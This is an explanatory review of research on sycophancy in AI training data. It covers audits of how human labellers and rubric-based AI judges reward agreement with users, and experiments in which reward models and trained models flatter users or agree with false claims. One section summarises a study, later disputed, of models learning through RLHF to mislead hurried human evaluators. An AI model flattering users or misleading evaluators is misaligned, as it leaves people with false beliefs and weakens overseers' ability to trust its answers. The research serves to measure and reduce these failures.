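Chatbot Arena is a public website where ordinary users enter their own prompts, compare two responses that usually come from different models, and vote for the better one. Community Alignment is a research dataset meant to capture how people's values differ. Its annotators, from five countries, chose the best of four responses. Three members of the Meta team also helped create Community Alignment, which is a possible conflict of interest because that dataset looks best in the comparison.

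According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the people who labelled the responses in Community Alignment also wrote the prompts, though about 2% of the time they received a ready-made opening prompt. Arena voters and HH-RLHF workers also judged replies to their own messages, so comparing the three datasets can't test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that having people judge replies to their own prompts makes models more sycophantic.

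The grader is Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, working from detailed instructions. It first lists the user's claims and labels the validity of each. For example, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, "turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, and "remote work is more productive" is contested. It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong response could do. It then places each response on a scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Leaving out a relevant objection counts as mild agreement and scores 4, one step above a neutral response. Fixed rules then combine the claim's validity with the type of response to determine whether the response is flagged for inappropriate agreement.

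The team tested the grader against human labels twice. Three of the authors marked whether each of 299 responses contained inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275 (91.97%). It also matched the agreed verdict of five experienced annotators on 92 of 99 further examples (92.9%). All 24 of its errors in the first test were false alarms, so it flags sycophancy slightly too often. In both tests, the people labeling discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, which makes those labels look more certain than independent judgments would.

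Neither percentage measures how well the grader judges whether one response is more agreeable than the other, which is what the agreement margin depends on. Most of the grader's errors in the second test were between neighbouring steps of the scale, such as implicit and explicit validation. These errors have little effect on the flag, but they can turn a tie into a win or a loss.

### The margins with and without ties

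Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and graded the conversations in which the user made at least one claim. For Community Alignment, they paired the chosen response with each of the three rejected ones. The last column of the table excludes ties.

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Agreement margin (points) | Wins for the more agreeable response, ties excluded |
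|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52.5% |

On the margin, HH-RLHF seems to favour agreement somewhat more than Arena does. But the margin mixes two quantities:

$$\text{margin} = (1 - t)(2w - 1)$$

Here $t$ is the share of ties and $w$ is the share of untied pairs in which the more agreeable response wins. For HH-RLHF, $w$ is 35.5 / (35.5 + 24.9), or 58.8%, and for Arena it is 28.4 / (28.4 + 19.8), or 58.9%. Each figure has a sampling error of about one point either way, so the two are practically the same. The margins differ because Arena has more ties.

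The fairer number for comparing two groups of labellers' tastes is $w$, because ties depend largely on which responses the labellers happened to see. By that measure, when the two responses differed in agreeableness, anonymous website visitors favoured the more agreeable one as often as Anthropic's paid workers had, which is good evidence that the 2022 workers were not unusual. A developer about to train a model on the data should also consider $t$, because a tied pair contains no direct signal about agreement.

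Ties explain only part of the low margin for Community Alignment, since even without them the more agreeable response wins 52.5% of the time. Another reason may be how the project generated its responses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, point out that all four came from a single model, which the project had prompted to give answers reflecting diverse values. The responses therefore differ more in subject and emphasis than in style. If they also differ in agreeableness by only a step or so, while two Arena models often differ by several, labellers would be less likely to notice the difference. The audit counts a one-step difference the same as a six-step one.

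Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the task mattered too. Someone voting on Arena may pick the response they like, while an annotator on a project about values may think harder about what a response ought to say. The two explanations have quite different implications for production data, but the audit can't separate them because Community Alignment differs from Arena in both respects. Language is a less likely cause, since the margin was +0.7 points when the team repeated the analysis on English conversations alone.

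The team also reports that the chosen response in Community Alignment was the single most agreeable of the four 5.3% of the time. This low figure is weak evidence that annotators didn't favor agreement, because it depends on how many sets had a single most agreeable response. If only a fifth did, annotators choosing at random would have picked it 5% of the time.

The team then regraded some of the pairs with two other models. Without ties, the more agreeable response won this often:

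| Grader | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.8% | 58.9% | 52.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 56.2% | 60.6% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.6% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The effect has the same direction with every grader, and it is always at least as large in Arena as in HH-RLHF. The Community Alignment result is less stable and comes much closer to the other two when Gemini 3.1 Pro is the grader, though this could partly be because the graders covered different sets of pairs.

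The overall figures are more consistent than the individual judgments behind them. On pairs from HH-RLHF and Arena that all three models graded, any two models gave the same answer (one response was more agreeable, the other was, or they tied) only 54% to 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.29 and 0.41.

Random grading errors would make a real preference look weaker. Suppose the more agreeable response wins 65% of untied pairs, but the grader picks the wrong response as more agreeable 20% of the time. The measured share would be 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2, or 59%, close to the figures for HH-RLHF and Arena. The true preference could therefore be stronger than the table shows.

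Other errors could instead make the preference for agreement look stronger than it is. If a grader tends to mistake fluent, confident responses for agreeable ones, the audit will count wins due to fluency or confidence as wins for agreement. Unlike the 2023 regression, the audit also did not hold other features fixed.

### Conversations in which the user is wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the pairs by the validity and subject of the claims to separate warranted agreement from sycophancy. They reported margins for groups with more than 100 pairs, and the table gives some of these margins in percentage points.

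| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The mix of conversations also affects the overall margins. About 92% of the HH-RLHF conversations contain a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where users talk much more about themselves. But Community Alignment still has by far the lowest margin on valid factual claims alone, so the mix can't fully explain its low overall margin.

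The team concludes that these results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. It thinks the pressure towards sycophancy is confined to particular combinations of claims, users and labelling instructions. The HH-RLHF column fits this view quite well, since its workers favoured agreement by about 15 points when the claim was valid but by only 3.4 when it was an invalid moral claim. This narrows the 2023 finding, because much of the workers' preference for agreement was for agreeing with people who were right.

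In the Arena column, the margin for invalid moral claims is higher than for either kind of valid claim, which is the opposite of what the team's reading predicts. Contested moral claims come next at +19.6, even though the audit's own rules call for a balanced response to contested claims. At least in moral and personal matters, Arena voters seem to have favoured agreement most where it was least justified.

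The +23.4 margin is uncertain. If the group is close to the minimum size of 100 pairs, sampling error alone could move the margin by about 15 points in either direction, which would still leave it above zero. It is also the highest of many noisy figures, so luck probably raised it somewhat. The group may also include conversations in which the invalid claim and the moral claim are different claims, because the audit classifies a conversation by its least valid claim and by every subject it touches.

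The binary flags are a more direct test because they mark agreement that the grader judged unwarranted on any subject. In HH-RLHF, the grader flagged only the preferred response in 8.8% of pairs and only the rejected one in 6.4%. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% for Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% for Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues interpret these small gaps as further evidence that the preference for agreement weakens when agreement is inappropriate.

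The gaps are small mainly because the two responses in a pair usually have the same flag. When only one response was flagged for inappropriate agreement, HH-RLHF workers chose it 57.9% of the time, almost as often as they chose the more agreeable response overall. Arena voters chose the flagged response 55.3% of the time and Community Alignment annotators 50.4%. So for the 2022 HH-RLHF workers, most of the apparent weakening disappears when pairs with matching flags are excluded. Both HH-RLHF and Arena show a modest preference for unwarranted agreement.

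Some of the preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of assistants that wrongly correct people. The grader separately flagged responses that challenged a claim without good reason. When only one of the two responses did this, Arena voters chose the other one about three times in four, and labellers in the other two datasets about three times in five.

The margin also varied with how open the user seemed to disagreement. For valid claims, Arena's margin was +21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 when the user seemed open to it. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment had the same pattern. For invalid claims from users who invited criticism, Arena's margin was −3.5, so its voters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The voters wrote the prompts themselves, so this result is consistent with people mostly meaning it when they ask for honest feedback. Of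 the three datasets, Arena has the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement, which raises its overall margin.

The Community Alignment results are less clear-cut when the analysis covers only annotators in the United States. The margin is +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones, again the reverse of the team's general pattern, but the +10.1 comes from only 125 conversations and is very imprecise. For contested claims that users made about themselves, the margin in the same group is −14.2, so annotators tended to reject responses that agreed with such claims.

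All of these splits depend on the grader correctly identifying who was right. If Gemini makes the same mistake as a user, it will label the user's claim valid and count agreement with it as warranted. These errors move sycophantic pairs into the groups where agreement looks harmless, which makes the team's reading seem better supported than it is.

The team did not train any models on these labels, so the audit provides evidence about the direction and size of the preference but not about its effect on trained models.

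### Refusals, criticism and preferences that change sign

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly in high-stakes conversations, where a mistake could do the most damage. The margin rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points, and in Community Alignment it stayed close to zero.

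Refusals may explain part of this. Movva and colleagues searched seven preference datasets for features that distinguish winning responses from losing ones, without choosing the features in advance. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break these differences down into 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. They used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate how much it changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

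In Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. The Meta grader can count complying without challenging a bad premise as implicit validation. If the high-stakes conversations include many harmful requests, these preferences alone would raise the margin in Arena and lower it in HH-RLHF. They could also account for some of the +23.4 for invalid moral claims, which would then reflect annoyance at refusals more than a preference for being told one is right. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by removing every pair that contains a refusal and recalculating the margins.

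Movva and colleagues also checked whether people in different datasets prefer the same things. They had GPT-5 mini compare 10,000 random pairs of responses from each dataset on a dozen general features, and found that several features made a response more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another. Flippant jokes made responses more popular on Reddit and Arena but less popular in HH-RLHF. Reddit users preferred responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harmful consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them. Most people who vote on a Reddit thread didn't ask the question, so this difference is consistent with people liking criticism more when it is aimed at someone else. It is only weak evidence, though, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

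Community Alignment also shows signs of sycophancy. Its annotators were 12 points more likely to choose a response that put things optimistically and left out criticism. A response to a request for advice can be optimistic without endorsing any claim the user made, so the agreement margin can be near zero even when annotators favor optimistic answers.

However, a pattern in the labels does not show why annotators preferred some responses to others. Community Alignment annotators disfavoured responses that stressed environmental sustainability, by 34 points, although three-quarters of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that this was probably because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Annotators may also have disfavoured criticism because it was irrelevant to the request. A model trained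 on these labels could still learn to avoid criticism in general, even when the user needs it.

Preferences about tone vary between datasets in a similar way. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compared Arena with PRISM, a dataset of about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial subjects. PRISM's labellers favoured more polite and less casual language than Arena's voters did. Both groups favoured responses that were more confident and more factually correct. These shared preferences should favour accurate corrections, but less so when the corrections are hesitant.

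Developers often mix several preference datasets, as Meta did for Llama 2. Movva and colleagues warn that opposing preferences in such a mixture may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. It is also hard to choose one public dataset to stand in for production data, because Arena votes show a clear preference for agreement and Community Alignment shows very little.

### Comfort and framing in personal advice

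Requests for personal advice often contain no claim that a grader could call valid or invalid. Cheng, Yu and colleagues built a test called ELEPHANT for such cases in *Social Sycophancy* (2025). They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. An assistant can protect face by offering comfort without criticism, or by not suggesting that the user has misunderstood the situation.

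To see whether preference data reward this, they took 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. PRISM supplied 946, LMSYS-Chat-1M (from the group behind Chatbot Arena) supplied 359, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge, supplied 99. GPT-4o then marked whether each preferred and rejected response did any of four things:

- offered emotional validation, meaning reassurance and empathy without criticism
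- used indirect language, such as hedged suggestions in place of plain advice
- proposed only indirect action, such as taking a deep breath, that would leave the user's situation unchanged
- accepted the user's framing of the problem without question

Cheng and colleagues found significantly more emotional validation and indirect language in preferred responses than in rejected ones, but no difference in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing. The preference analysis in the version published at ICLR in 2026 covers four datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences in that analysis as significant but small.

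The two behaviours that labellers rewarded are matters of wording. Accepting a mistaken framing is closer to the concern raised in the 2023 study, because it leaves the user's error in place. Emotional validation is harder to judge, because ELEPHANT does not test whether the comfort was warranted. On their face, the results suggest that people reward a kind manner more than agreement on substance.

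The lack of a difference in framing is weak evidence, though, because assistants almost always accept the user's framing. In a separate part of the study, eight language models accepted it in 90% of their responses to advice questions, compared with 60% for human advisers. If each response in the preference datasets independently had the same 90% chance of accepting the framing, only about 18% of pairs would contain one response that accepted it and one that didn't. If labellers chose the accepting response in 56% of those pairs, which is the size of the agreement effect in the 2023 regression, preferred responses would accept the framing about two percentage points more often than rejected ones. That is about the smallest difference a test on 1,404 requests can detect.

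## Expert annotators and written labelling guidelines

The labellers for HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment were not selected for subject knowledge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still recruit human specialists to label data, although they have the strongest AI models to do the work instead. If specialists favour agreement less than crowdworkers did, the 2023 finding may overstate sycophancy in production data.

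Expert-labelled data usually differs from crowdworker data in more than the annotators' expertise. Expert annotators may spot errors that a crowdworker would miss, but they also usually have written guidelines on what to reward, and they often judge conversations between the assistant and somebody else, so the assistant is not responding to their own beliefs. Any of these three differences could lower the agreement margin on its own, and each should produce a different pattern in the labels.

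### What knowledge, instructions and distance should each change

An annotator's knowledge should affect her labels when the user makes an error in her field. If a user writes that antibiotics cure colds, a pharmacist will probably reject the response that agrees. She will also recognise when a surprising claim is correct, so her labels may favour warranted agreement at least as much as a crowdworker's do. If knowledge reduces the margin by which annotators prefer agreement, that margin should shrink for false claims in the annotator's field but not for true ones.

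Expertise should help much less with personal advice. A chemistry degree doesn't help an annotator judge whether a user was unfair to her sister, and the worst response may contain no false sentence. Expertise helps only partly with praise. An engineer can see that a user's program will crash, but she still has to decide how much praise it deserves, and she may like the response that opens with a compliment. In the 2023 study, praise for arguments the user liked was the only form of sycophancy that rose in every test of Anthropic's preference training. Specialists may therefore help least with the form of sycophancy for which the older evidence is most consistent.

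Instructions can change labels on any subject, but only on the points they cover. A rule about false premises should lower the margin on factual mistakes but do little about flattery. A rule can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Some penalised length so heavily that they scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Guidelines that told annotators to mark down agreement could similarly produce an assistant that contradicts people who are right.

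An annotator's distance from the conversation should lower the margin more generally, including for praise and personal advice, because the compliment is meant for someone else. It should also lower the margin when the user is right. But the degree of distance varies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF workers as playing the part of a user, whereas Arena's voters are real users asking their own questions.

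Distance from the claim can't be the whole explanation either. Community Alignment's annotators mostly judged replies to their own prompts and barely favoured agreement. Annotators with no stake in a claim may still believe it, and the workers in the 2023 misconception experiment sometimes chose the persuasive falsehood even though they had not written the false claims.

### How NVIDIA chose and instructed its annotators

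NVIDIA has published two preference datasets that resemble commercial labelling more closely than HH-RLHF does. For the earlier one, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI. The annotators were not subject specialists, so NVIDIA filtered out prompts containing code, which they lacked the expertise to judge.

HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA required a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts, software-engineering experience for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. The general prompts, 46% of the 40,476 samples, had no such requirement. Science and code together make up about a third, so despite these requirements, most of the samples come from people whom NVIDIA did not select for subject knowledge.

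Nearly all the prompts in both datasets come from other people's conversations with chatbots.

| Data | Subject knowledge required | Instruction about errors | Whose conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | None | Fact-check claims and don't reward falsehoods | The annotator's own |
| HelpSteer2 | None | Mark responses that fail to address a false premise | Someone else's |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general | None | Generally prefer the response that addresses a false premise | Someone else's |
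| HelpSteer3-Preference, science and code | Degree or work experience | Same rule | Someone else's |

The general and science parts of HelpSteer3-Preference offer the best comparison for judging the effect of expertise, because their prompts come from the same collection of chats and their annotators, all from Scale AI, followed the same guidelines. Their subject matter differs, though, so a lower margin on false claims in the science part would suggest such an effect but not prove it.

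The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines tell annotators to rank responses by overall helpfulness first, then by correctness and completeness, then by clarity. Within correctness, instruction-following and factual accuracy take priority. Annotators may not use AI tools, but they may search the web to check facts, which the workers in the 2023 misconception experiment could not do. Annotators also score each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities and must justify their choice in a sentence or two.

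The rule on false premises is the part of the guidelines most likely to discourage sycophancy. A separate checkbox for responses that should have addressed a mistake in the prompt is narrower, because annotators may tick it only if the omission makes the response confusing or misleading.

The guidelines contain no rule about flattery or about agreeing with a user's opinion. The top helpfulness score goes to a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". If a user shares a short story and asks whether it is brilliant, an annotator could reasonably read that as a request for encouragement, so even a specialist who follows the guidelines conscientiously could reward flattery.

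NVIDIA also told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, including questions from people who feel depressed or suicidal. That removes many of the conversations in which false reassurance would do the most harm. A low margin in this dataset would therefore be weak evidence of how the same annotators would judge those conversations.

### Signs that correctness mattered more

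The ratings in HelpSteer2 suggest that annotators cared a great deal about correctness. Across responses, correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.943, up from about 0.85 in NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset. Correctness scores therefore account for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness scores (0.943 squared), which leaves limited room for agreement with the user to raise helpfulness separately. However, the correctness scores are the annotators' own judgments, so an annotator who believed an agreeable but false response would rate it highly on both. And if few prompts contain a mistaken belief, even a strong preference for agreement on those prompts would barely change the correlation.

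In HelpSteer3-Preference, words associated with correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", appear in 62.4% of the written justifications for science prompts and 49.4% of those for general ones. The difference may arise because specialists pay more attention to errors, but science questions also have right answers more often than requests for stories do.

The dataset also gives a reason for caution about relying on written rules. Under its guidelines, length should rarely affect the ranking, and annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the general, science and code parts and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from quality. The model scored the better response higher 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the worse response was longer. For a reward model trained on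 the multilingual part, whose annotators came from a different company and followed nearly the same guidelines, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

This could happen even if the annotators followed the rule. If longer responses in the training pairs were usually more complete, the reward model could have learned to treat length as a sign of quality. It could learn to treat agreement the same way, the risk Bhattacharjee and colleagues see in datasets where many of the users' claims are valid.

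### No published sycophancy measurement

No one appears to have published a measurement of sycophancy in HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3-Preference, or in a reward model trained on either, although both datasets are public.

The nearest evidence comes from other reward models. Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy persisted in five of them, including the model then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They tried to remove several biases by deleting the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to each one. This reduced the biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, but did not work well on sycophancy. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, so a tentative correction would be at a disadvantage against a confident falsehood.

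Shapira and colleagues compared three public reward models, the largest roughly ten times the size of the smallest, and found that they favoured agreement on a similar share of prompts, so a larger reward model is not enough to remove the bias. Neither study includes an NVIDIA model, and neither comparison isolates the effect of expert labels. The studies do show that high scores on general benchmarks don't rule out sycophancy, which matters because such scores are NVIDIA's main evidence for the quality of its data.

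### Evaluators with little time

If expertise works by helping people detect errors, evaluators who can't check an answer properly should reward whatever sounds convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on such evaluators' judgments. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages, and programming problems from the APPS dataset. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions.

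Wen and colleagues report that after RLHF, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had learned to choose the right answer without learning to explain it well, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. This would be expected if evaluators couldn't verify an answer themselves and so judged it largely by its explanation.

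A later check of the code casts serious doubt on the main result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are therefore not reliable estimates of how much hurried labelling distorts a production model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll do not dispute the general idea that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

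Even with sound code, the study could not have shown how much of the preference for agreement would disappear if annotators knew more or had longer to check. It mainly compared models before and after training, rather than hurried evaluators with unhurried ones or specialists with laypeople. The evaluators also didn't have to choose between agreeing with a user and correcting one.

### Shared biases and agreement between annotators

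Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels. In HelpSteer2, the first round of helpfulness scores had a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones) of only 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified the guidelines, reviewed the work and removed annotators whom they distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. These steps raised kappa to 0.706, and dropping the roughly 10% of samples with the widest remaining disagreements raised it to 0.791. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

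HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.89 for agreement between annotators, but this figure partly reflects filtering. Before calculating it, NVIDIA kept the three closest of up to five judgments on each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. Kappa was almost identical for general prompts (0.896), science (0.894) and code (0.897), so by this measure the specialists agreed with one another about as much as the generalists did.

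Filtering of this kind can strengthen a bias that most annotators share. Suppose each of five annotators independently has a 60% chance of preferring the agreeing response, and the dataset records the majority's choice. The agreeing response will then win 68% of the time, and its margin will rise from +20 points to about +37. If the annotators lean towards correction instead, the same procedure strengthens that preference. Filtering is most harmful when it discards the judgment of a specialist who noticed a false premise that her four colleagues missed.

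Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose one way a whole workforce could come to share a bias. They suggest that annotators under sustained strain, for example from disturbing material, high quotas or insecure contracts, may start to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. They distinguish this preference from sycophancy because a validating response needn't endorse anything the user believes. But when a distressed user needs a qualification or a challenge, a response that validates them without offering one is sycophantic in the sense used here.

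In their model, if a fraction $f$ of the labels come from annotators in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the validating response by $\delta$, the preference rate across the dataset shifts by $f\delta$. With $f$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 15 points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which shifts the reward by about 0.12. With the penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, even this small shift would lead ideal training to more than triple the odds of the validating response relative to the other one.

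Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, because the shift affects the average as well as the noise around it. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Agreement checks can fail to reveal the problem because the affected annotators agree with one another. Testing a reward model on held-out labels from the same workforce can also fail to reveal it, because those labels contain the same shift.

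All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no data from annotators, and most of their evidence about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from people comparing ordinary responses. NVIDIA filtered out unsafe material beforehand, so its annotators saw few disturbing prompts, though some annotators could already have been under strain from other work for the same vendor.

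Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study of the responses of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, at three stages of its training. The pilot could show whether their measures of validation work, but not whether annotators' strain caused any difference between the stages. Their most direct prediction is that an annotator's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this would require records of what each annotator saw and chose over time, which developers and their labelling vendors do not publish.

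## AI judges that score by rubric

An AI judge has no quota to meet and no stake in what the user believes, but it still needs a standard for a good response, which a developer can supply as a rubric. With rubric scoring, nobody has to choose between two responses, so there may be no human preference to audit. Any bias towards agreeing with the user has to come from the criteria, how the judge applies them, or the responses the model happens to write.

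### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in general terms. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and the reward depends on how well a response meets them. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = w_1c_1(x,y) + w_2c_2(x,y) + \cdots + w_kc_k(x,y)$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Checking a mathematics answer against a known solution is the special case with a single criterion of weight 1. With a longer rubric, the same kind of training can be used for requests that have no answer key, such as those for advice.

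Researchers also use rubrics where an answer key exists. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, a rubric can add information about the quality of the reasoning, which a right-or-wrong reward does not provide. Subject specialists can also contribute their knowledge through the criteria. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use rubrics shaped by specialists' feedback.

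A common training algorithm for such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt, the judge scores each of them, and the algorithm compares each score with the average for the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ of response $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

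Suppose a user writes that his laptop is new, so he doesn't need to back up his thesis. The model writes four responses, and a judge scores each from 1 to 5 under one of two rubrics. The scores are then rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Response | Score for supportiveness | Advantage | Score for correcting mistakes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly | 5 | +1.26 | 1 | −1.26 |
| Agrees, but mentions backups in passing | 4 | +0.63 | 2 | −0.63 |
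| Lists ways to make a backup without comment | 2 | −0.63 | 4 | +0.63 |
| Explains that new drives fail too | 1 | −1.26 | 5 | +1.26 |

Given the same responses, the first rubric trains the model to agree with the user and the second trains it to correct them. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring responses.

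Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. If three responses score 4 and the most agreeable one scores 5, that response gets an advantage of +1.73, which is more than the warm agreement got in the table. A rubric that gives agreement one extra point can therefore reinforce it quite strongly when the responses are otherwise equally good. If all four responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

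### Twenty values that favour sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who audited the human preference datasets, also tested whether a judge's rubric can make a model more sycophantic. To find values likely to cause this, they started with 3,602 drawn from 308,210 real conversations between people and AI. Claude 4 Sonnet first rated how likely each value was to produce a sycophantic model if a judge overvalued it. For the top 200, it then read 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic response and a more appropriate one, and predicted which response a judge devoted to that value would prefer. From the 50 values most strongly linked to sycophancy, the team chose 20 that were not near-synonyms. The 20 include empathy, courtesy, mentorship and respect for expertise.

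Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. Neither its instructions nor the rubrics mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics come close to requiring it. Under the rubric for social harmony, the best responses "avoid contentious corrections" even if the user has the facts wrong. The supportiveness rubric penalises responses that challenge the user's position. The empathy rubric is milder, since it rewards attention to the user's feelings and leaves room for a kind correction.

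Each of these "emphasized" rubrics had a "suppressed" partner that prioritised the opposite quality. The partner of the social harmony rubric, for example, rewarded factual corrections even when they caused friction.

The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on each of the 40 rubrics, and one more copy with a neutral judge. The team took the training prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena but didn't use the human choices in those datasets. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored them from 1 to 5.

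After 1,000 training steps, the team tested every copy on about 3,300 new prompts in which a user makes a claim that is invalid, contested or impossible to verify. The grader for this test had notes on each claim's validity but did not see the training rubric.

| Training judge | Inappropriate agreement | Difference from neutral (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasized rubrics (average of 20 models) | 39.88% | +1.99 |
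| Neutral judge (one model) | 37.89% | – |
| Suppressed rubrics (average of 20 models) | 36.93% | −0.96 |

The overall gap between emphasized and suppressed rubrics was 2.95 points. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points, followed by narrative integrity (accepting the user's account of events) at 4.66 and social harmony at 3.97.

A gap for any single value is weak evidence, because with 3,300 prompts each model's rate has a sampling error of about ±1.6 points. The consistency across all 20 values is much more convincing. For every value, the model trained on the emphasized rubric agreed inappropriately more often than the model it was paired with. If the rubrics made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about one time in a million.

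It is less certain how much of the gap comes from the emphasized rubrics and how much from the suppressed ones, because the neutral figure comes from a single training run, while the other two each average 20. If the neutral figure is a point too high, the suppressed rubrics had almost no effect and the emphasized ones produced nearly all of the gap.

### What the experiment says about production models

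Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected the values adversarially, so the experiment shows that this mechanism can work but doesn't estimate how often it happens in practice. They repeated the training with 20 values drawn at random from the catalogue. Emphasizing self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement relative to the suppressed rubric, while emphasizing realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity or clinical precision reduced it.

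The random values aren't a fair sample of developers' rubrics either. Developers choose training criteria deliberately, and a company building a consumer chatbot probably gives more weight to empathy and courtesy than to clinical precision. Several of the random rubrics also penalise responses that please the user at the expense of the facts, which a rubric for an ordinary value might not do. The result supports only the modest conclusion that the direction of the effect depends on what the rubric says.

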